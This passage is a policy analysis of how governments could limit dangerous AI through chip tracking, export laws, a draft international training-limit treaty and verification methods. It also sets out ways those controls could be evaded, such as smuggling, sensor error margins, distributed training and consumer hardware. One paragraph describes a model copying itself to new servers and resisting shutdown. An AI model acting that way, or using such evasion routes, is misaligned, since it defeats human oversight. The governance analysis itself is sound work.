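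The second method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The server times the reply, which a smuggler can delay but not speed up. Suppose a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so even if the signal travelled at full speed both ways, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. China's Hainan island is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China.

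The main weakness is that someone could extract the key from a chip in Shenzhen and use it on a computer in Singapore to impersonate that chip. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that chips need better protection against tampering. A smuggled chip can also stay offline, so that the seller learns it is missing but not where it went.

How soon this could work is disputed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates shipment tracking as ready for use, but location tracking by secure hardware as lacking even working prototypes. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of a bill to require it, says Nvidia privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's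 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This suggests that the basic method works, though it does not prove that the method would withstand a hostile government with the chip in its own laboratory.

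Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, would make chipmakers track exported chips and report suspected diversion. A House committee approved a version in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose location signals or something weaker, such as periodic audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) objects that the text doesn't require the audits to be random, so someone diverting chips could prepare for them.

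On 3 December congressional leaders finished clearing the bill and two others for inclusion in the annual defence act, according to Eastland. One of the others, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more say over chip exports. The other, the Match Act, would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. ASML still gets about 20% of its revenue from China, although it is barred from selling its most advanced machines there. None of the three bills was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

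Location tracking would not show what a chip is doing or who is renting it. Governments would have to inspect data centres to find that out, and they would need a rival's agreement to inspect those in its territory.

### Why chip controls cannot recall a model

The Taiwanese case illustrates the difference between training a model and running one. If the 74 servers that allegedly reached China hold the usual eight B300 chips each, they contain 592 chips, equivalent to about 1,350 H100s. These would take almost six years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run. But each server can run its own copy of Kimi K3, so the shipment could run 74 copies at once.

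Sastry and colleagues recognise this difference, so they want governments to regulate development as well as use. They also advise exempting small amounts of hardware to protect privacy and ordinary computing. A state that took this advice would not regulate many of the machines that can run a published model.

As long as training a large model requires thousands of chips, chip controls can limit who trains the next one, and perhaps delay it by months or years. They do not delete the weights of existing models, so even if every chip factory closed tomorrow, people who had downloaded Kimi K3 could keep running it on the servers they already own.

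## What would an international data-centre agreement require?

Neither the United States nor China has the right to inspect data centres in the other's territory, and each would probably allow such inspections only under a treaty that bound both.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Barnett does, drafted such a treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, through a halt that could last for decades. They admit that the political will for this does not exist. The draft is still useful for the narrower problem of the spread of dangerous models, because it gives numbers for rules that other proposals leave vague.

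### How much training would the treaty allow?

The treaty would treat training runs differently according to their size:

- above 10^24 FLOP, it would ban them;
- between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval and would have to accept monitoring;
- below 10^22 FLOP, developers could do as they liked.

For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, it would ban any further training above 10^23 FLOP.

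These limits are below the computation used to train existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the largest Chinese runs known in October 2026 took about 20 times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling this low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because they want a margin for better algorithms, which let developers get more out of the same computation. Arms treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

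To get approval for a mid-sized run, a developer would have to show officials its training code and data, estimate the FLOP it would use, and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and agree in writing before training began. Each government could therefore veto such training in the other's country and in every other member state. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away, but they could remember what they read, so developers would risk revealing trade secrets to a rival power.

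The treaty would do little about models that are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues accept that states cannot stop people from using the many whose weights are available. The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would prevent only large modifications. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for each token, so retraining Kimi K3 on ten million tokens would take about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the amount that would need approval, but it may well be enough to remove a model's safeguards. No article specifically forbids developers to publish weights, so the treaty would limit the spread of dangerous models by ensuring that developers made fewer of them.

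### Which chips would have to move?

Inspectors cannot enforce a training limit on chips they do not know about, so the treaty would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared site that inspectors can visit. A cluster is a set of chips that are in one place, share a fast connection or work together on a job. Very few private individuals own enough chips to be affected.

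Owners would still own their chips. Large data centres could stay in place under monitoring, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country would give the treaty's technical body a register of its clusters, update it every 90 days, and announce any movement of AI chips two weeks ahead. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, because someone might repair it.

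The number 16 is based on how long a hidden cluster would take to break the rules. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week and the higher threshold of 10^24 in two years. They assume that the chips use low-precision arithmetic, which is faster. At the precision developers more commonly use, the longer run would take about five years. The owner of a small cluster could therefore secretly exceed the lower threshold, but reaching the higher one would take years.

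The treaty's limit was designed for training and is poorly suited to running models, because it is based on arithmetic speed and not memory. A server with eight B300 chips, which can hold Kimi K3, counts as about 18 H100-equivalents and would have to move to a declared site. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory but does arithmetic no faster than an H100, so two eight-chip H200 servers count as exactly 16 H100-equivalents. Anyone could keep them without monitoring, even though together they have about as much memory as the B300 server and can also hold Kimi K3.

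Governments would also have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. For small clusters, each country's own authorities would have to rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians and undercover operations against illegal dealers. The authorities could also offer to buy the chips.

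The treaty's text gives countries 120 days to register all covered clusters and move them into declared sites. The timetable in its appendix is slower. Authorities would monitor clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would take until the second year to deal with the smallest. Most of the world's AI compute is in large data centres, so authorities would be monitoring most of it early. The last clusters would be the hardest to find, especially in China, where smugglers have brought in hundreds of thousands of chips. The owners of those chips have good reason not to declare them, and American officials would have to take the Chinese count partly on trust.

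### Following new chips from the factory

Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory, through packaging and assembly, to a declared site. They would also monitor the factories that make high-bandwidth memory. Any factory that could not feasibly be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. Because there are so few suppliers, this is one of the easier parts of the treaty, although China's own chip industry makes it harder than it would have been a few years ago.

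The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors to watch the gates of certain former missile factories for 13 years and to weigh, or sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Chips are harder to monitor from the gate, because thousands fit in a van and an AI chip looks much like other chips from the outside. Inspectors would probably have to count them on the production line.

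The most important chip factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States. A similar agreement could cover the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC without forcing China to treat Taiwan as a state.

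Members could usually sell one another chips, but they could sell chipmaking machines only if the United States and China both agreed. Scher and colleagues are stricter about the machines because AI chips typically last only a few years, while a country that built a chip factory and then left the treaty could keep making more.

### Can inspectors tell what a chip is doing?

The treaty would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted inference from banned training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how inspectors could do this without stealing the models they inspect.

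Verification would start with declarations, in which owners report their large clusters and the work they do on them. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

1. the declared work really took place;
2. it obeyed the rules;
3. the declared clusters did no other work in secret;
4. no large cluster is missing from the declarations.

A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks, so Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points. One layer uses features inside the chip, two use devices attached to the servers, and three depend on people.

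Chips could keep signed records of the code and data used to produce a given model. A feature called secure boot makes a chip start only with approved basic software, which could then sign these records. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced versions of the necessary features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried some of them in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could defeat the current versions. According to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable security technologies from Intel and AMD in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, so flawed chips might have to be replaced. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

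Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both governments can examine the design and technicians can attach them to existing servers. A network tap, for example, copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and a trusted computer checks whether the sample fits the declared job. The most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign the parts that connect the chips.

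The other method uses power meters and similar sensors. Inspectors rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the declared training and check whether they get roughly the same results. They then estimate how much electricity all the declared work should have needed and compare this with what the chips used. If the chips used much more, they were probably also doing undeclared work.

The sensors' margin of error could hide runs that exceed a low limit. If inspectors' estimates for a site with 100,000 H100s could be wrong by 3%, the owner could hide the work of 3,000 chips, which at the usual precision would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about ten days. Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips working for several months. In three months, 3,000 H100s can do about 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much as Scher and colleagues would allow. Sensors of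 this kind could therefore support a treaty with a higher limit, but could not enforce the limit Scher and colleagues propose.

Scher and colleagues would begin with cruder methods, giving inspectors continuous access to the sites and possibly making owners connect their servers with slow cables. Servers training one model together need fast connections because they constantly exchange adjustments to its weights, whereas servers that each run a separate copy of a finished model exchange very little. Slow cables would therefore make large training runs impractical with the methods of 2025 but leave inference mostly unaffected. If inspectors still could not rule out banned training, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

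Verification that relies on people needs no new technology. Governments could reward and protect whistleblowers, question employees, and spy on one another as they already do. The draft treaty would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Large projects involve many people who might talk. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's report on Gemini lists 1,254. However, a government could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal team, and as AI systems do more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about it.

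Satellite images and electricity records help find large sites, but Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement, because a government could disguise a data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has secretly converted them into data centres.

The table shows how close each method is to practical use.

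| Method | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and registers | Ready | Owners can lie |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Ready | Miss small or well-hidden sites |
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Ready; nuclear inspectors use both | Intrusive, and may expose secrets |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Ready | A small, loyal team may keep a secret |
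| Slow cables between servers | Available, but little tested for this purpose | New training methods may need less communication |
| Power meters and rerun jobs | Sensors exist, but the analysis needs more research | Margin of error |
| Network taps | Partial versions possible; the best need new hardware | Encryption can hide the data |
| Security features in chips | Early versions on sale | A state may be able to break them |

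Secure chips would take the longest. Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that security features able to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might be ready within months. Scher and colleagues rely on this estimate and did not shorten it, because they had seen no significant progress by late 2025. Once the features were developed, manufacturers would have to build them into new chips. Scher and colleagues hope that technicians could instead adapt existing chips in one or two years, provided governments already knew where those chips were.

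Countries would also want proof that inspectors were not stealing their models. One solution is a small, separate computer cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting country supplies and runs the machines, so it can trust the results. The inspected country controls the building and everything that leaves it, and might let out only a "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues describe how this could work, but governments have not yet built such a cluster.

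All these methods are better at detecting large training runs than misuse of a finished model, which Scher and colleagues say is much harder to check for. They accept this limitation because, in 2025, they doubted that existing models could do much to help create superintelligence. If a published model could already help someone build a weapon, monitoring under the treaty would have to cover inference too, and they do not know how hard that would be.

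### Military sites and surprise inspections

Armies and intelligence agencies own clusters far larger than 16 H100-equivalents, and some use them for work unrelated to AI that they will not want foreign inspectors to see. The draft treaty would therefore let these sites restrict visits and rely more on automatic monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members may find this unfair. It would also give a government that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do so, because inspectors would have the least access to sites run by the organisations best able to keep a secret.

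A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site that the suspected country might not have declared. That country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and would have to accept at most 20 such visits a year. But the inspection could go ahead only if every member of the treaty's Executive Council agreed. The first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory.

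Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention is stronger because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. A veto under the AI treaty would look suspicious, and the other side could respond by leaving or suspending its own compliance, but it still could not see what was in the building.

### Can a treaty restrict ideas?

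Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods for general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. By one estimate, algorithmic improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a treaty's initial limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to a single H100 within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Police would soon have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both wrong and impractical.

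Members would have to forbid anyone to fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not improve general abilities. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which research was banned and which was only monitored. The distinction would often be hard to draw, because a more efficient way to train a medical model may also help train a language model.

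Banned research would leave little physical evidence, so enforcement would focus on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They also cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to do banned work, track where they were employed, and place auditors in organisations that might be continuing that work.

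This might stop large, open programmes. Most researchers want legal, well-paid jobs, and they would have fewer colleagues to learn from if nobody could publish. States have also paid scientists to change fields. From 1994 an international centre funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could develop a new approach to AI without attracting attention. If they published their method, it would spread more easily than a model's weights, because a paper is a much smaller file and needs no special hardware to read.

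American law might also be an obstacle. Since 1946, the United States has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. The government dropped its case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could decide whether this is constitutional. A ban on computer science would affect far more people and invite the same constitutional challenge.

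### Who would run it, and who would stay outside?

The Executive Council would appoint the head of the technical body, set the budget and approve changes to the rules. The United States, China and any country they later admitted to the council would all have to agree to every decision. If the head saw an urgent danger, he or she could change the training limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

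This arrangement allows quick decisions and reflects where the chips and developers are. But other countries would have to obey limits they had no vote on, and an Indian or French developer would need permission from Washington and Beijing for a mid-sized training run. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join once they understand the danger, or under pressure from the two powers.

States that refused to join would have trouble buying AI chips or the machines to make them. They could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use, but members could cut off this access too. If the pressure failed, the draft would permit sabotage and, as a last resort, military attack.

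If the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would have some time to bring in other countries. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next country would probably take a couple of years if both stopped. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues think that record is inadequate for superintelligence because a single failure could be fatal. It would also be inadequate for open-weight models, since one country outside the treaty could train a dangerous model and publish it.

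Members could leave with a year's notice, but they would first have to hand over their large clusters and chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for such a strict condition. They mention ways to make it enforceable, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters. Without some such mechanism, a great power could leave and keep its chips.

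### A treaty that allows development to continue

The AI Futures Project, an American research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, proposed a more permissive agreement in July 2026. It calls the proposal Plan A. The group's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* explains its four labels, A to D, for different ways of developing artificial general intelligence. Under Plan A, the United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly, so that neither had to fear that the other would neglect safety to get ahead.

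According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would track 98.5% of chips and gather them in audited data centres called "whitesites". AI would advance rapidly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, when models reached the level of human geniuses, development would pause while researchers worked to make them safe. Developers would then deploy millions of them. Scher and colleagues want development to stop long before models reach that level.

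Tracking 98.5% of chips would be a great improvement on the present, but it would still leave a lot of hardware untracked. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling imply that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of that is 330,000. A single owner with all of them could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about nine days. The chips would probably be spread among many owners, but Scher and colleagues are right that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total.

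The danger from a hidden project also depends on what other developers are doing. Under Plan A, legal projects would have far more chips, so a hidden project would probably stay behind them, whereas it could take the lead under a complete halt. This advantage of Plan A matters less if the hidden developer publishes its model's weights, because a model can help someone commit a crime even if better models exist.

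Plan A also depends on a favourable timetable. The same summary estimates that the necessary verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and assumes that developers would need about ten years to assemble enough computing power that nobody can track. Consumer hardware is one possible source of this computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that even China could not secretly enlist 5 to 10% of the world's computers for a hidden project. If consumer hardware production seemed likely to roughly double, however, Plan A suggests redesigning consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. Another option is a cap-and-trade system, in which governments fix the total number of chips and buyers trade the permits.

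The two proposals also suggest different approaches to publishing research. Scher and colleagues would stop people from publishing dangerous methods. Planned Obsolescence's response to Plan A, *total research transparency would be nice*, favours openness as a way to identify frightening developments and stop them. If every laboratory had to disclose its research, it would be harder for a secret project to gain an unexpected lead. But each published improvement would also reduce the number of chips a hidden project needed, so openness suits a treaty that manages development better than one that tries to halt it.

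### Nuclear inspections and relations with China

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply and still agreed to inspections. Under the START treaty of 1991, each could deploy at most 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. They exchanged the coordinates and plans of their bases, promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. They also shared the data their missiles transmitted during test flights.

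START inspectors had an easier task than AI inspectors would, for two reasons. Missiles and bombers are large, and once inspectors had counted them, they did not need to know what the weapons were doing from hour to hour. AI inspectors would have to monitor chips continuously, because a chip that answers customers' questions can be switched to banned training within the same day. Small violations also mattered less under START, because a country that hid ten missiles gained almost nothing against an opponent with thousands of warheads. A developer with a few thousand hidden chips could defeat the purpose of an AI treaty.

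Even successful inspections can end when relations worsen. Inspections under New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it.

American and Chinese officials have discussed the risks of AI since a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 China published a global action plan that called for international cooperation on AI. But no public agreement between the two governments limits training or lets either inspect the other's data centres.

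The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, doubts that such an agreement would help. It argues that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid enforcement, and that new rules would probably disadvantage the United States more. That history is a good reason not to rely on promises, but a weaker argument against a treaty whose inspectors could count chips and turn them off, because the United States would not have to assume that China was honest. The objection is strongest where inspectors would still need China's cooperation, such as to enter a military site or find smuggled chips.

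Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries start with smaller steps. They could set up hotlines, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, and tell each other about large training runs in advance. They could also test inspection methods at a few sites before agreeing to any limit. None of these steps would stop a developer from training and publishing a dangerous model, but the two governments could learn which inspection methods work before they had to depend on them.

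## What would weaken limits based on chips?

Chip limits work only while training a dangerous model takes thousands of chips and governments know where nearly all of those chips are. Either condition could fail. Barnett lists 15 developments, which he calls pathways, that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and he rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
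|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips | Cheating the devices that monitor chips |
| Training thresholds | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and longer inference | Training across distant sites; failure of research restrictions | None |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without human help | None | None |
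| Politics | None | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

By these ratings, three of the five political pathways are reversible, but only one of the ten technical pathways is. A government that rejects inspections today could change its mind after a disaster, but by then technical changes might have made it impossible to count the chips or stop the training.

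The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the milder rating for methods of training across distant sites looks doubtful. These methods spread through published papers, as other algorithmic improvements do, so governments would hardly find them easier to withdraw. That rating makes sense only if governments can still counter the methods by tracking chips.

Smuggling and ordinary sales both make chips harder to track. Barnett adds that a government expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, so long public negotiations over a treaty would give its future members time to hide hardware. A way to make AI chips without today's enormous factories would weaken limits even more, but he thinks this is unlikely soon because new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature.

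Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control the machines that can run it, because they cannot verify that every copy has been deleted. A model could weaken that control if it could obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. Barnett notes that such a model could spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm, but a dangerous one might be extremely hard to stop.

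### Algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If a model takes 9,000 chips to train today, then a year from now an equally capable one would take 3,000 chips at the low rate and 150 at the high rate.

Cheaper hardware adds to the effect. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (March 2024) projected that the cost of training a model to a given capability would fall a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and a 1.37-fold yearly gain in the computing power that a dollar buys, which together give almost the same rate.

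At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100 chips perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, which is 500 times less than 10^26. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the gap closes after log 500 / log g years, so the time depends heavily on g. The table gives the results for 16 chips and for 160, which start 50 times short. Its first row uses the rate that Rahman assumes for a world in which a treaty restricts research.

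| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 16 chips are enough | Years until 160 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 15.3 | 9.6 |
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The owner would then need another year for training. At the threefold rate, ten times as many chips would bring the date forward by only about two years, so good policing of small clusters cannot make up for continued progress in algorithms.

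The example assumes that progress continues at a steady rate and helps small clusters as much as large ones, but some improvements may work only in very large runs. It also ignores memory. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, and 16 H100s might not hold a model large enough to benefit. These simplifications may make the small cluster look more dangerous than it is.

The highest estimate needs to be interpreted with care because it comes from an analysis of catch-up progress, or how quickly later developers can match an existing model. They have an easier task than the first developer, since they know the goal is possible and can often learn from the leader's published methods or train on its model's answers. If frontier development halted, they would have fewer new discoveries to copy.

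The example could also be too reassuring, because progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump might come with little warning. Scher and colleagues also worry that alternatives to deep learning, the method behind all current frontier models, might need far less computing power from the start.

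Nobody knows whether a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today would be dangerous enough to justify limits on chips. By the time 16 chips could train an equally capable model, society would have had years to build defences against such models. The calculation gives the date when chip limits would stop preventing a particular capability, which could come before or after that capability matters.

### Training across distant sites

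Chips that train one model together normally need very fast connections, so developers put them in one place. Researchers have been reducing how much data the chips must exchange. In one family of methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. This works with much slower connections.

According to Rahman, the largest published decentralised training run produced Covenant-72B, a model with about 73 billion weights, and used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 0.5% of 10^26 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale and adds that it still used specialised AI chips. But the methods have improved quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups earlier trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents, and says it is unclear whether such methods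 can keep up with the frontier.

Covenant-72B is far behind the frontier, but training it took about half the computation allowed under the strictest proposed limit, above which Scher and colleagues would ban training outright. That is 48 times the amount above which they would require approval.

Rahman, who works at the same institute as Barnett and Scher, built a simulator to estimate how much training a well-funded developer could do if each of its sites stayed below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The cost rises much faster than the amount of computation because coordinating many sites wastes computation. Even the $3.8 billion run would produce a model only about as good as one trained efficiently in a single data centre with 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

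The first of these figures is much better supported than the last. A run of 10^24 FLOP is only twice the size of one already completed. For the largest runs, Rahman extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to runs with up to 250 times as many. The simulator also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of words of fresh text, more than anyone has yet assembled from the open web.

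If the simulator is even roughly right, the size of a training run is limited by the total number of chips that governments fail to track, not by a cap on the size of each cluster. Spreading a 10^25 FLOP run over ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much as running it in one place, mostly because it takes more chips. The need for more chips helps a government that registers chips individually, so Rahman favours chip registers, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary detective work. Barnett suggests internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, but he concedes a competent adversary might evade detection, and Rahman expects little from this approach.

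Frontier training still takes thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, so governments could limit it without controlling all computing. As the number of chips needed falls, the most sceptical view, that of the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, becomes more plausible. He regards AI as ordinary distributed computing and thinks that governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which summarises his argument, warns that large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade.

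Large developers also have a commercial reason to improve these methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports projections that training clusters will need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest American power plant can supply, while utilities already struggle to meet demand. Splitting a training run across sites would let developers draw power from several parts of the grid. One feasibility study that Rahman cites describes 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable.

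Inspectors could find data centres of that size, and a law could count linked sites as one, as the American rule of November 2026 does. But companies would publish or leak improvements that also work for small sites. To prevent this, a government would have to restrict research that its own developers need for lawful reasons.

### Phones and personal computers

Ordinary devices are a poor substitute for AI chips because slow connections and small memories waste most of their nominal computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project's Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. That would be hundreds of millions of machines.

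The share of devices needed would shrink as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a model equal to today's best would need 0.2 to 0.4% of today's devices. If the world has about 8 billion phones and computers, that is 15 to 30 million of them. A criminal group would still have great trouble assembling that many, but a government, or a company whose software already runs on most of them, might not.

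The number of consumer devices is also growing, although much more slowly than the number of AI chips. Astral Codex Ten expects the total computing power of consumer hardware to double by the mid-2030s at current rates. Plan A would consider redesigning or rationing consumer hardware at about that level, which rapid economic growth driven by AI could bring about sooner.

Personal computers are far better suited to running finished models than to training them, because each machine can answer its own user without exchanging data with the others. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) points out that millions of American laptops and other devices already contain AI accelerators that sit idle most of the day. It recommends that the United States use them alongside data centres to increase its AI capacity. More of the world's inference would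 then run on machines that no chip treaty covers, and a government that later wanted to monitor it would have to interfere with equipment in people's homes.

### Longer inference and automated research

A training threshold also misses abilities that a model gains after training. Developers can let a model reason for much longer before it answers, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. Rahman cites research suggesting that, up to a point, extra inference can replace extra training. A model trained just below a threshold might then match one trained well above it, if its owner could afford the extra inference.

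Barnett thinks existing limits might still help if dangerous results took a great deal of inference, because only large clusters could supply it and inspectors would already be watching those. But small clusters can also produce a lot of text. Sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips can hold Kimi K3 and would escape monitoring under the draft treaty. Running at 40% of their top speed, they could generate at most about a trillion tokens in a year, using the rule of thumb that each token takes two operations per active weight. If one attempt at a hard problem took 10 million tokens, they could make 100,000 attempts. The real number would be lower, because inference often uses chips less efficiently than training does.

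Inference is also becoming cheaper. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price per token falls about 40-fold a year. At anything close to that rate, a small company could afford a method two years after only a large company could.

The most serious threat to limits based on chips is a model that can do AI research. Barnett warns that such a model could produce rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, without any training run large enough to break the rules. It would also undermine restrictions on researchers, because officials can interview a few thousand specialists about their work but not copies of a model running on undeclared machines. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median predictions for when AI research would be automated ranged from 2028 to 2033.

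Faster research would shorten the times in the earlier table. If the yearly gain rose from threefold to ninefold, 16 chips would be enough after 2.8 years instead of 5.7. But both human and AI researchers have to test their ideas, and a small hidden project lacks the computing power to run those tests. The AI Futures Project calculates that a state hiding 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade before its AI could improve itself fast enough to give the state a decisive advantage (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). That forecast is about an AI far more advanced than today's models, so it does not rule out earlier harm from weaker ones.

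### Lower thresholds, memory limits and research restrictions

Governments could respond to algorithmic progress by lowering the training threshold. To offset a threefold yearly gain, the draft treaty's threshold for banned runs would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^21 after five years. That is less than half the amount Scher and colleagues would now leave unregulated. Universities and small companies would need permission for work that is routine today, even on models with no dangerous use.

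A lower threshold also does not limit clusters that nobody inspects, so governments would have to keep reducing the permitted size of uninspected clusters too, eventually down to single chips and home computers. Barnett acknowledges that this would make chip tracking harder and more intrusive.

A memory limit is more precise. The draft treaty counts only arithmetic speed, but a site with more memory can train a larger model. Rahman proposes that governments register every cluster that exceeds either a speed limit or a memory limit. A developer using smaller sites would then have to train a model too small for its training data or split the model among several sites, both of which reduce efficiency. Rahman concludes that combining the two limits would make evasion substantially more expensive. The combined limits would also cover some small clusters, such as the 16 H200s above, that can run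 large published models.

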